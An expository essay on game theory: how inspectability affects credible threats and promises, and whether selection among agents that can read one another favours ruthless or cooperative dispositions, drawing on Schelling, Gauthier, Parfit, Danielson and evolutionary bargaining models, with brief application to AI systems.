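# Inspectable agents, credible threats and selection for ruthless dispositions

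## What makes a threat credible, and what does inspection change?

An inspectable agent is one whose conduct others can predict before they deal with it, because they can read its code, know its values or judge its character. Inspectability (or transparency) comes in degrees. A program with published source code is a clear case, while a shopkeeper known around town never to haggle is a weaker one. Inspectability interests philosophers and economists because it can make honesty advantageous, since people will make a deal with someone whose good faith they can see. But an agent that others can see will extort, retaliate or never yield can also win concessions that a more reasonable agent cannot, because people will give in to someone who is clearly willing to hurt them.

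How bargaining works and how selection works both affect which of these characters would become common among agents that read one another.

### Threats, promises and commitments

Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who used the same tools to study wage talks and nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a declaration that you will respond to the other party's conduct by doing something you would clearly rather not do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is therefore a threat, while telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway.

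An agent makes a commitment when it binds its own later action, and the commitment influences others only if they can see it. A promise is a commitment that the other party can hold the agent to or waive. A disposition is a settled tendency to act a certain way in given circumstances, even when doing so harms the agent's interests at the time. It can have the same effect as a commitment without any act of binding, since a vengeful person will take revenge without a contract that requires it. A ruthless disposition is a real tendency to extort, to carry out threats even at the agent's own expense, or never to yield. A kind disposition is a real tendency to cooperate and not exploit others, either unconditionally or only with those who do the same.

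Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India that describes such dispositions. The Bhats and Charans, bards of western India, carried bullion through places where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to gash himself with a dagger and, if that failed, to kill himself or behead his own child. The robbers mostly gave way, because they feared having a bard's blood on their heads and knew that bards kept their word.

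### A demand for 4 out of 10

Suppose a target holds 10 and a threatener demands 4 of it. If the target refuses, the threatener can do damage that makes the target lose 8 and the threatener lose 1. The possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Target ends with | Threatener ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 10 | 0 |
| The target pays | 6 | 4 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | 2 | −1 |

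The first case is an opaque threatener, meaning the target can see nothing that binds it to its threat, and it decides what to do at the last moment. Once the target has refused, the threatener can no longer gain the 4. Carrying out the threat would leave it at −1 and walking away would leave it at 0, so it walks away. The target can predict this, so it refuses and keeps its 10.

Game theorists express the point through subgame perfection, which requires that each player would still want to follow the plan at every later stage of the game. A plan to carry out a one-off threat fails this test. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, which applies this theory to future AI systems, fully rational agents never carry out such threats because nobody would believe them. People behave differently in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split of some money and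 the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, according to the same agenda, giving up money to punish the proposer even though there is no later round in which to recover it.

The threatener in the example could get its 4 by binding itself to carry out its threat. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the "power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He described a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the papers. His limit is now really $16,000, so the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

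The threatener can do the same by visibly binding itself to carry out the threat. The target then chooses between 6 and 2 instead of between 6 and 10, so it gives in. The threatener gains 4 without losing the 1 it would lose by carrying out the threat. This is why Schelling could remark that threats need to be carried out less often when they are more certain to be carried out.

This works even if the threat would hurt the threatener more than the target. If the threatener would lose 20 instead of 1 by carrying it out, the target would still be comparing 6 with 2. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow his brains out on your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. Whether you give it to him depends on whether you know he has arranged to have no choice, just as it would if he had only threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

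The threat also has a promise inside it. A target that expected the damage whether or not it paid would have no reason to pay, so the extortionist must be reliable in both directions. Here the promise costs nothing to keep, since doing the damage after payment would only lose the threatener 1. (Nothing in the numbers stops it from coming back next week with a second demand; the example assumes that it comes once.)

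The target can also bind itself. If it visibly commits to refusing before the threatener has done anything, the threatener gets −1 by binding itself and 0 by leaving the target alone, so it makes no threat and the target keeps 10. But if each binds itself before seeing what the other has done, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which leaves the target with 2 and the threatener with −1, the worst result for both. Schelling therefore advised a target to display its obstinacy before the threatener commits itself. He gave the example of trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock, so that a robber who reads the sign has no reason to threaten the driver.

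Real dispositions, such as a temper, have an advantage over contrived commitments because no third party can be paid to undo them. The seller of the house could undo the buyer's commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release him from his bet. Schelling noticed that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that the people who most easily seem vengeful are probably those who are. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit later named two pure cases: the threat-fulfiller, which always carries out its threats, and the threat-ignorer, which never gives in to threats.

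### What if the target can only sometimes see the binding?

So far the target has seen either everything or nothing. Let it instead read the threatener's binding with probability *d*, and let it refuse whenever it does not read it. A bound threatener then gets 4 with probability *d* and −1 otherwise, so its expected gain is

4*d* − (1 − *d*) = 5*d* − 1.

An unbound threatener gets 0, so being bound gives a higher average payoff when *d* exceeds 0.2. This threshold is low enough that a threatener does better on average by being bound even if its resolve is detected only one time in four.

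More generally, if the demand is *g* and carrying out the threat costs the threatener *c*, the threshold is *c*/(*g* + *c*). It rises with the threatener's cost but does not depend on the harm to the target, provided that the harm is larger than the demand. With a cost of 20 in place of 1, *d* would have to exceed 20/24, or about 0.83. So the old intuition that a threat should hurt the other side more than oneself is irrelevant when the target sees perfectly, but regains some force when the target may miss the signal. Schelling accepted that if a fully committed threat may go unheeded, the side with more to lose from carrying it out may decide not to make it.

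Against a bound threatener, the target's expected payoff is 6*d* + 2(1 − *d*), or 2 + 4*d*. This rises with *d* because the target does better if it knows about the commitment. But when *d* is below 0.2, no threatener has reason to bind itself, and the target keeps its 10. Just above 0.2, threateners start to bind themselves. The target's expected payoff drops to about 2.8, and it recovers only to 6 at *d* = 1. In this example, a little legibility is worse for the target than either none or a lot. The example also explains Schelling's observation that a kidnapper who cannot reach the family can expect no ransom.

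This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the target refuses whenever it sees no binding. Refusing makes sense only while the target thinks an unread threatener is probably not bound. At even odds, refusing is worth half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6, the same as paying. If bound threateners became common enough, targets would start paying even when they saw no binding, and bluffers would collect too. A value of *d* also does not settle how well an inspector can tell resolve from bluff.

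### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are the standard simple models of cooperation and conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the first with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with one's accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving counts as cooperating, and driving on counts as defecting. The payoffs below are from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the first player's listed first.

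| First player, second player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting yields 0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if the other defects. So both defect and get −2, though both would prefer the −1 they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Neither player can make a promise that the other can believe. That promise would have to be "I will cooperate if you do", because an unconditional promise to cooperate would let the other defect and get 0, leaving the promiser with −3.

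Suppose the players move in turn, and the second mover has bound itself to such a promise. If the first mover reads the promise, it cooperates and both get −1. If it fails to read it, it defects, the promiser defects in reply, and both get the −2 they would have had without the promise. Any chance of being read therefore makes the conditional promise worth having, whereas the threat is worth having only if that chance is above a threshold. This advantage for kindness is fragile, because if both players must move at once, a promiser that mistakes a defector for a cooperator gets −3.

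In Chicken, you swerve if you are sure the other driver will go straight, because −1 is better than −10. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, both choose at random, each going straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred meetings. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can expect 1, leaving the other with −1. A visible refusal to yield is useful in Chicken, as a visible promise is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it settles what the other player should expect.

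It also need not be wasteful. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, analysed a game much like Chicken in which two players may each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. If they have no shared understanding of who should give way, each claims it 99% of the time and has an expected gain of zero. If both know who will insist, that player gets 99 and the other still gets zero.

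Inspection can increase or reduce the danger. Clifton observes that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen, so transparency encourages dangerous commitments. But a country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is ready, and so may keep their two commitments from colliding.

Promises and threats also differ in how they build a track record. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that keeping four promises gives others a reason to believe the fifth, whereas someone whose four threats all succeeded has never had to carry one out, and so hasn't shown that they would. On that reasoning, ruthless agents stand to gain more from inspection than honest ones, who could already build a reputation without it.

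### Selection

Evolutionary game theory doesn't require players to calculate, as the players so far have. Each individual carries a strategy, which may be hardwired, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The process can be biological, with payoffs counted in offspring, or cultural, with people copying whatever seems to work.

The usual model is the replicator dynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out a version in which a type's share of the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Suppose cooperators and defectors each make up half of a population, meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with everyone given a base of 5 to keep the totals positive. Cooperators average 3 and defectors 4, so the population average is 3.5. The cooperators'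 share falls from 50 per cent to about 43, then to about 36, and keeps falling.

A type is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of any other type cannot displace it. Newcomers must do no better against the common type than the common type does against itself. If they do equally well, the common type must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, but defection is, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −3 while the defectors get −2 from one another.

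In the Hawk-Dove game, the biologists' version of Chicken, two animals contest a resource worth *V*. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses *C*, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves share. When *C* is larger than *V*, neither pure type is stable, because hawks do well among doves and badly among hawks. The population balances where the proportion of hawks is *V*/*C*. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, 40 per cent are hawks, and hawks and doves both average 1.2. Selection can therefore sustain a good deal of aggression without any inspection, and aggression is limited because hawks keep meeting other hawks. These results assume that individuals meet at random and cannot tell in advance which type they are facing, and inspection removes the second assumption.

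### Selected or chosen

An agent may choose to bind itself because it has worked out that doing so is to its advantage. A disposition may also spread because the agents that had it happened to prosper, even if none of them had worked out its advantages. Either process can occur without the other.

If everyone is perfectly readable and a proportion *r* of targets always refuse the earlier demand for 4, a threatener that chooses its commitments inspects each target first, leaves the refusers alone, and never loses. A threatener that is extortionate by nature threatens everyone it meets and averages 4(1 − *r*) − *r*, or 4 − 5*r*. Once more than 80 per cent of targets refuse, it does worse than a type that threatens no one, and selection works against it. But its inability to choose its targets is part of what makes its threats credible. The chooser has to find a way to bind itself each time,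 and a target may doubt that the commitment will hold.

The distinction is less clear for AI systems, because developers may choose a system's disposition, training may produce one that nobody chose, and users may then copy whichever systems do well. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that AI systems lack the signals evolution gave to people, such as visible anger, but that training among other agents could give them humanlike bargaining habits. Some AI systems might be far easier to read than any person. The limiting case is a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. However, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the possibility that systems produced by large-scale training will be as opaque to one another as human brains are, in which case *d* could stay low.

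Would selection among agents that can read one another favour real ruthlessness as much as real kindness? A threatener with a *d* above 0.2 already profits from a target that gives in. But it is unclear whether the ruthless would still do well once the other agents have been under selection too, so that more and more of those they meet refuse to give in, make threats of their own, or deal with someone else.

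## Does the case for transparent cooperators also support transparent threateners?

A conditional promise to cooperate is riskier when both players must move at once, because the promiser may mistake a defector for a cooperator. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, asked how accurately agents must read one another for such a promiser to benefit.

Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show that self-interested people have reason to act morally. The argument compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what benefits it most. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer, so its kind disposition is conditional. Gauthier took people to be translucent, meaning that others can judge someone's disposition more accurately than by guessing, but can still be wrong.

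### When constraint pays

Suppose agents meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation is worth *u″*, mutual non-cooperation is worth *u′*, and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, it mistakenly cooperates and is exploited with probability *q*. In all other cases, neither agent cooperates.

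Every agent therefore starts from *u′* and gains or loses from there. A constrained maximizer gains *u″* − *u′* when it meets and recognises its own kind, and loses *u′* when a straightforward maximizer takes it in. Its expected payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u′* each time it exploits a constrained one, so it can expect

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

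Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's payoff is larger. Cancelling *u′* and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The term (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) is the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. The rest of the expression is the loss from meeting cheats, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

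With *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, or 1 + 1/*r*. Recognition must therefore be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times as likely if a tenth is. Gauthier's example in the book is an evenly divided population in which constrained maximizers succeed in cooperating two-thirds of the time and avoid exploitation four-fifths of the time. Then *p*/*q* is (2/3)/(1/5), or about 3.3, which is just above the required 3. Constrained maximizers get an average payoff of 0.411, compared with 0.400 for straightforward ones.

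The margin is thin, and it depends on the starting mix. With the same *p* and *q*, constrained maximizers earn more only when they make up more than 3/7 (about 43 per cent) of the population. Under the replicator dynamics, they take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it. With full transparency (*p* = 1 and *q* = 0), constrained maximizers earn more at any share above zero, because they cooperate with each other and never lose to a cheat.

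Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation and still found the argument defective. He held that it arguably applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious objection to the claim that rational people would all choose constraint, but a much weaker one to a claim about selection, since evolutionary models are populated by rule-followers anyway.

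But the same reasoning applies to threats. The bound threatener that demands 4 also profits when others can read its disposition. Unlike a constrained maximizer, it doesn't need others of its own kind to profit.

### Parfit's bomb

Gauthier argued that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off. On this view, keeping a promise at a loss is rational. Parfit replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the same argument would make some disastrous acts rational, and used threats as his example.

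Two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb that would kill them both, to make the other a slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This seems well worth the risk, since the threat-fulfiller can see that threats no longer work. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to explode the bomb. The threat-ignorer refuses, and the threat-fulfiller explodes it, killing them both.

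The threat-ignorer used the same reasoning as a constrained maximizer and acquired the disposition it could expect to serve it best. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. If he is right, the benefits of being trustworthy likewise don't show that it is rational to keep a promise when breaking it would serve the agent better.

Gauthier needed a principle that covered promises without covering the coconut. Parfit considered three candidates:

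| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent… | Refusing the coconut | Keeping a costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| (A) reasonably believed, on acquiring it, that it would make life go better | Rational | Rational |
| (B) still has reason to believe that acquiring it made life go better | Rational if the disposition once saved the agent's life | Rational if the disposition has paid off overall |
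| (C) has reason to believe that having it is making life go better now | Irrational | Irrational if the agent could break the promise secretly |

Gauthier began with (A) and moved to (B), which deals with the simple version of the story because the fatal threat shows the threat-ignorer that its disposition was a mistake. Parfit then changed the story so that the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago without its disposition, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On (B) it should still refuse the coconut and die, even though the disposition is no longer any use to it. On (C) it may hand over the coconut, but (C) also allows people to break their promises. Trustworthiness mostly helps people while they are negotiating agreements, and when the time comes to keep one, they might do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to cheat.

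Parfit's other example, adapted from Schelling, separates a disposition from its effects even more sharply. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, which makes threats useless against him, and the robber can see this. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore stipulated that the robber has already seen the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now do only harm, but they come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that they are rational, which is very hard to accept.

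### Gauthier's change of mind

In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier accepted the parallel between promises and threats. He argued that if sincerely intending to retaliate was the best way to prevent an attack, it was rational to form that intention and to retaliate if the attack came anyway. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reports that some critics thought this discredited the case for promises too, because the retaliation would be morally monstrous and ruinous to the retaliator.

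In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence but not his defence of promises, which he called assurances to avoid the moral associations of the word "promise". He imagined two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better with the other's help, but the one who harvests first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. He is also a poor liar, so his neighbour will help him only if he sincerely intends to return the help. He can intend this only if he thinks he will have good reason to do it.

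To give that reason, Gauthier proposed that an agent should compare carrying out a commitment with never having made it. The farmer who returns the help is worse off than if he cheated, but better off than if he had harvested alone, so by this test he should honour the commitment. Gauthier applied the same reasoning to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich donor who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. By morning you have either been paid or not, and drinking can't change that. Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thought it was, because someone who would drink ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than getting neither.

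Threats usually fail the test. In another of Gauthier's farming stories, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. The farmer further along it stops contributing because he knows that the nearer one needs the lane and will maintain it alone if necessary. The nearer farmer threatens to let it go to ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had made no threat and done all the work himself. He has to carry out the threat only if it fails, whereas the promise in the harvest story has already worked by the time it must be kept.

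This test also excludes some promises that people would want to make. Gauthier gave the example of a farmer for whom exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising help has an expected value of 6.4, which is better than harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 rather than 5, so under the test he need not keep it. His neighbour can foresee this, and would get 8 from a promise that holds only when the farmer is lucky but 9 by staying out, so they don't exchange help.

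Gauthier therefore let agents apply the test to whole policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money in a particular case and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. If so, retaliating is rational. Likewise, an extortionist who has collected 4 from each of nine targets, and must lose 1 to punish a tenth, is still 35 ahead. The test excludes threats that, if carried out, would wipe out everything the policy had gained. Gauthier called such threats apocalyptic. If the extortionist would lose 50 by punishing the tenth target, a rational one could not do it, and so could not sincerely threaten it.

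So Gauthier's later theory excludes nuclear retaliation and Parfit's bomb, but it allows a profitable protection racket. He suggested that threats might be irrational among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them, but he did not develop the idea.

### Do promises and threats stand or fall together?

MacIntosh argued that Gauthier could not keep the case for transparent cooperators while dropping the case for transparent threateners. His most damaging point applies to both. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer no longer benefits from intending to return the help, and he would do better to intend to cheat. His wants have not changed, so if he judges his intentions by whether they serve those wants, he will revise this one, and his neighbour will foresee the change. MacIntosh called this the reversion problem. The retaliator faces it too, because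 an intention to retaliate is useless once the attack has happened.

MacIntosh also questioned Gauthier's view that avoiding threats is prudent. If a country could almost certainly prevent an attack by sincerely threatening to retaliate, refusing to make the threat means accepting a near-certain disaster to avoid an unlikely one. Keeping a promise and carrying out a threat both involve giving up an advantage at the time of acting, and MacIntosh held that the sacrifices differ only in degree. Gauthier has some grounds for separating them, since the promise-keeper at least ends up better off than when he started. But that isn't true of the farmer with the 20 per cent chance of bad luck, who has still made a genuine promise.

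MacIntosh then argued that the later theory gives contradictory advice. An agent that cannot rationally make a threat could have someone brainwash it into wanting revenge. This would make its life go better, so on Gauthier's account the agent should do it. But the agent would then have an intention that the same account rules out.

His own solution was for agents to change what they want. Before making a promise, a rational agent would come to care more about keeping its word than about its original goals. Before making a threat, it would come to want retaliation for its own sake. Carrying out either commitment would then satisfy the agent's new desires, so it would have no reason to abandon it. In the terms used here, the agent acquires a real disposition, and the reasoning supports ruthless dispositions as much as kind ones.

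### Can cooperators shut threateners out?

*Morals by Agreement* tried to keep threats out of bargaining. Gauthier's bargainers must respect the Lockean proviso, which roughly forbids them to improve their own position by worsening someone else's, compared with how each would have done without interacting. He argued that threats make no difference to bargaining because nobody would carry them out if it failed. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the book, because if agents can acquire a disposition to keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, it is hard to see why they could not acquire a similar disposition to carry out threats.

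Gauthier's better argument is that threats tend to leave both sides worse off, so rational bargainers would agree in advance not to make them. This works when each side can hurt the other, but it gives a strong agent little reason to give up threats against a weak one. Either agent can also bind itself in advance, the weak one to insist on the proviso and the strong one to reject it.

The remaining defence is exclusion. Constrained maximizers deal only with those who will deal fairly, so an agent with a visible habit of extortion loses their cooperation. The size of that loss depends on how much the agent would have gained from cooperating. If threatening a partner brings 4, the agent does better to threaten when trade with that partner would bring 3, but not when it would bring 6. Exclusion does not deter threats against someone who has nothing to offer, because the threatener loses nothing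 by it.

Exclusion also works better against cheats than against extortionists. A cheat needs a partner who agrees to do business, so anyone who recognises him can avoid being cheated by declining. An extortionist can still harm people who refuse to deal with him. Exclusion protects people from threats only if they can get out of the extortionist's reach or refuse his demands so visibly that the threat isn't worth making.

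### Players that read each other's rules

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson tested ideas like these by writing programs that played single Prisoner's Dilemmas after reading each other's strategies, and he let the strategies compete on Darwinian lines. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994), Danielson departed from Gauthier mainly in how his agent treats unconditional cooperators, the players that cooperate whatever happens to them. Gauthier's agent, which Danielson called a conditional cooperator, cooperates with everyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson saw no reason to be so generous to unconditional cooperators, so his "reciprocal cooperator" exploits them and cooperates only with players that would otherwise defect.

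Philipps's payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With perfect reading, the player in each row earns the following:

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
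| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator never earns less than any of the others and sometimes earns more. (The 2 it earns against its own kind requires an added rule that like cooperates with like. Otherwise, as Philipps points out, each would wait for a guarantee that the other couldn't give.)

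Gauthier called Danielson's creature a moral monster. Danielson defended it by arguing that conditional cooperators indirectly feed the cheats by keeping alive the unconditional cooperators the cheats prey on. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the cheats and the unconditional cooperators. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and he is appalled by what the policy would mean if the rabbits were people.

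The table also suggests that the monster's success is limited. Once the unconditional cooperators have gone, conditional and reciprocal cooperators both earn 2 from everyone still worth cooperating with, so selection no longer favors either. By then, full legibility has eliminated the most generous players as well as the cheats, and the survivors may or may not be willing to exploit a generous newcomer.

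Danielson insisted that Chicken was as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its results look worse for kindness. Philipps went through the simple rules open to a player that can foresee the other's move. The bully rule succeeds in Chicken by driving straight on against anyone who will swerve and swerving for anyone who won't. This rule would be foolish in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it means cooperating with defectors. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a bully gains 1 against every opponent who swerves and loses only 1 against one who doesn't, instead of the 10 it would lose in a crash.

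Two bullies reach a stalemate because each waits to see whether the other is soft or tough. Philipps proposed a second-degree bully, which reads the opponent's rule and drives on against ordinary bullies as well. If both players become second-degree bullies, the stalemate returns. He also noticed that the second-degree bully's rule is almost the same as that of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Both exploit the same players and cooperate with the same conditional players. They differ only against an opponent that always defects, where the cooperator defects in return and the bully gives way. Inspection therefore doesn't favour a single character that is kind or ruthless in every game. An agent can gain from being truly unyielding, though, because the bully gives way to opponents that visibly never will.

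In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) ran later simulations that set different kinds of reciprocal agents against each other. The economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had conjectured that fewer kinds would survive if they competed. Danielson found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperation but not enough to produce it. Hierarchies also emerged in which some cooperators exploited others. This counts against the hope that the surviving agents will be fair once reciprocity has beaten plain selfishness.

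### Does the difference matter to selection?

Gauthier identified a real difference between promises and threats: agents normally keep promises that have worked and carry out threats that have failed. But this difference doesn't separate kind agents from ruthless ones. An unlucky agent can end up worse off than if it had made no promise, and the gains from a long run of successful extortion can outweigh the losses from occasionally carrying out a punishment. At best, Gauthier's test separates commitments that have left the agent better off from those that haven't.

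Selection depends on a type's average payoff, not on whether any particular act was sensible, so most of the argument about rationality makes no difference to it. Parfit's threat-ignorer can spread even though refusing the coconut is as senseless as Parfit thought. Suppose that giving in to a threat leaves a target with 6, as before, and that a visible threat-ignorer normally keeps its 10 because nobody threatens it. With probability *e*, however, a threatener has a lapse, the bomb goes off, and the threat-ignorer gets −90. Its average payoff is then 10 − 100*e*, which is more than 6 as long as *e* is below 0.04. Threat-ignorers therefore spread at the expense of those who give in if lapses occur in fewer than one meeting in 25.

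The reversion problem also loses much of its force. It arises because an agent that reasons afresh at each stage will drop a commitment that has served its purpose. An agent with an inherited taste for revenge, or an inherited dislike of breaking its word, has no such calculation to make. MacIntosh's agents have to find some way of changing their own desires, whereas selection can produce agents that have those desires already. (Parfit allowed, similarly, that believing Gauthier's theory might be good for people, and denied that this would make it true. A useful belief could spread by selection either way.)

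Selection depends on how the other party fares. Those who correctly recognize a constrained maximizer gain by dealing with it, and it does better as its kind becomes more common. A threatener's targets lose by meeting it, so any type that can refuse or avoid it has an advantage over those that give in, and the threatener gains less as such types spread. However, a single threatener can prosper in a population that gives in, while a single constrained maximizer among cheats has nobody to cooperate with and does worse than they do if it sometimes misreads them. Ruthlessness can therefore get started more easily, and conditional cooperation is harder for cheats to displace once it is common.

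## Which bargainers does selection favour when toughness is visible?

A visible extortionist prospers while most of the agents it meets give in, but its success changes the mix of agents it meets later. Economists have modelled this process in bargaining, where a tough agent insists on a large share and loses out when deals fall through as a result.

Many of these models build on the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim part of a pie at the same time. If the claims fit within the pie, both players get what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. The game has many equilibria. For example, claiming 3 out of 10 is the best reply to someone who is sure to claim 7, and the reverse is also true. The equilibria alone don't predict how the pie will be divided, so some economists have asked which claims would survive selection.

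### Obstinate and responsive types

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) lets players recognise each other's strategies before making their claims. An obstinate type claims the same amount whoever the opponent is. A responsive type, which Ellingsen calls "sophisticated", claims whatever the opponent leaves and behaves much like Philipps's bully in Chicken.

The model assumes that two responsive types split the pie evenly. Khan (2018) points out in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* that they therefore don't really respond to each other. Without some such rule, they would reach the same stalemate as two bullies. The model also assumes perfect inspection, so nobody can pretend to be obstinate. According to Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Ellingsen refers to truthful communication between the players but does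 not describe how it works. Pairs form at random, and nobody can look for a better partner. Selection follows the replicator dynamics.

When the size of the pie is certain, Ellingsen found that selection favours obstinate types who insist on at least half, and that the only outcome is an even split. Dawid and Dermietzel specify that no population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. The populations that come closest have a majority of obstinate types who claim exactly half, and the rest are responsive types. These populations are neutrally stable, meaning that a few newcomers can never do better than the residents but may do equally well, in which case selection does not remove them.

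### Dividing a pie of 10

In a population where everyone insists on 5, bargainers always reach agreement and earn 5 each. A newcomer who insists on 7 earns nothing, because 7 and 5 add up to more than the 10 available. A responsive newcomer earns 5 like everyone else, so it can survive but has no advantage.

A population of responsive types also earns 5 each, but it is much easier to exploit. A greedy newcomer who insists on 7 gets 7 from everyone it meets, so its type spreads. As greedy types become more common, they meet each other more often, and both earn nothing when they do. If a proportion *g* of the population is greedy, a greedy type averages 7(1 − *g*) and a responsive type averages 3*g* + 5(1 − *g*). The two are equal when *g* is 0.4, and each then earns 4.2. This is a version of the Hawk-Dove game, with the responsive types as doves. A type insisting on 5 would get 5 from the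 responsive 60 per cent and nothing from the greedy 40 per cent, for an average of 3, so it could not spread.

But a greedier type could. A newcomer who insists on 8 also earns nothing from the greedy types, but it gets 8 from the responsive ones, for an average of 4.8. Since 7s and 8s both live entirely off the responsive types, the 8s always earn more, and they replace the 7s. They are then open to invasion by 9s in the same way. In general, a demand of *x* balances with responsive types when *g* is (*x* − 5)/5:

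| Greedy demand | Greedy share of population | What greedy and responsive types each earn | What a newcomer insisting on 5 would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 40% | 4.2 | 3 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Each new type does well at first but leaves everyone worse off once it is established. When a type that demands the whole pie meets a responsive type, it gets all 10 and the responsive type gets nothing. The demanding type spreads until it has nobody left to exploit, and by then almost every meeting ends without a deal.

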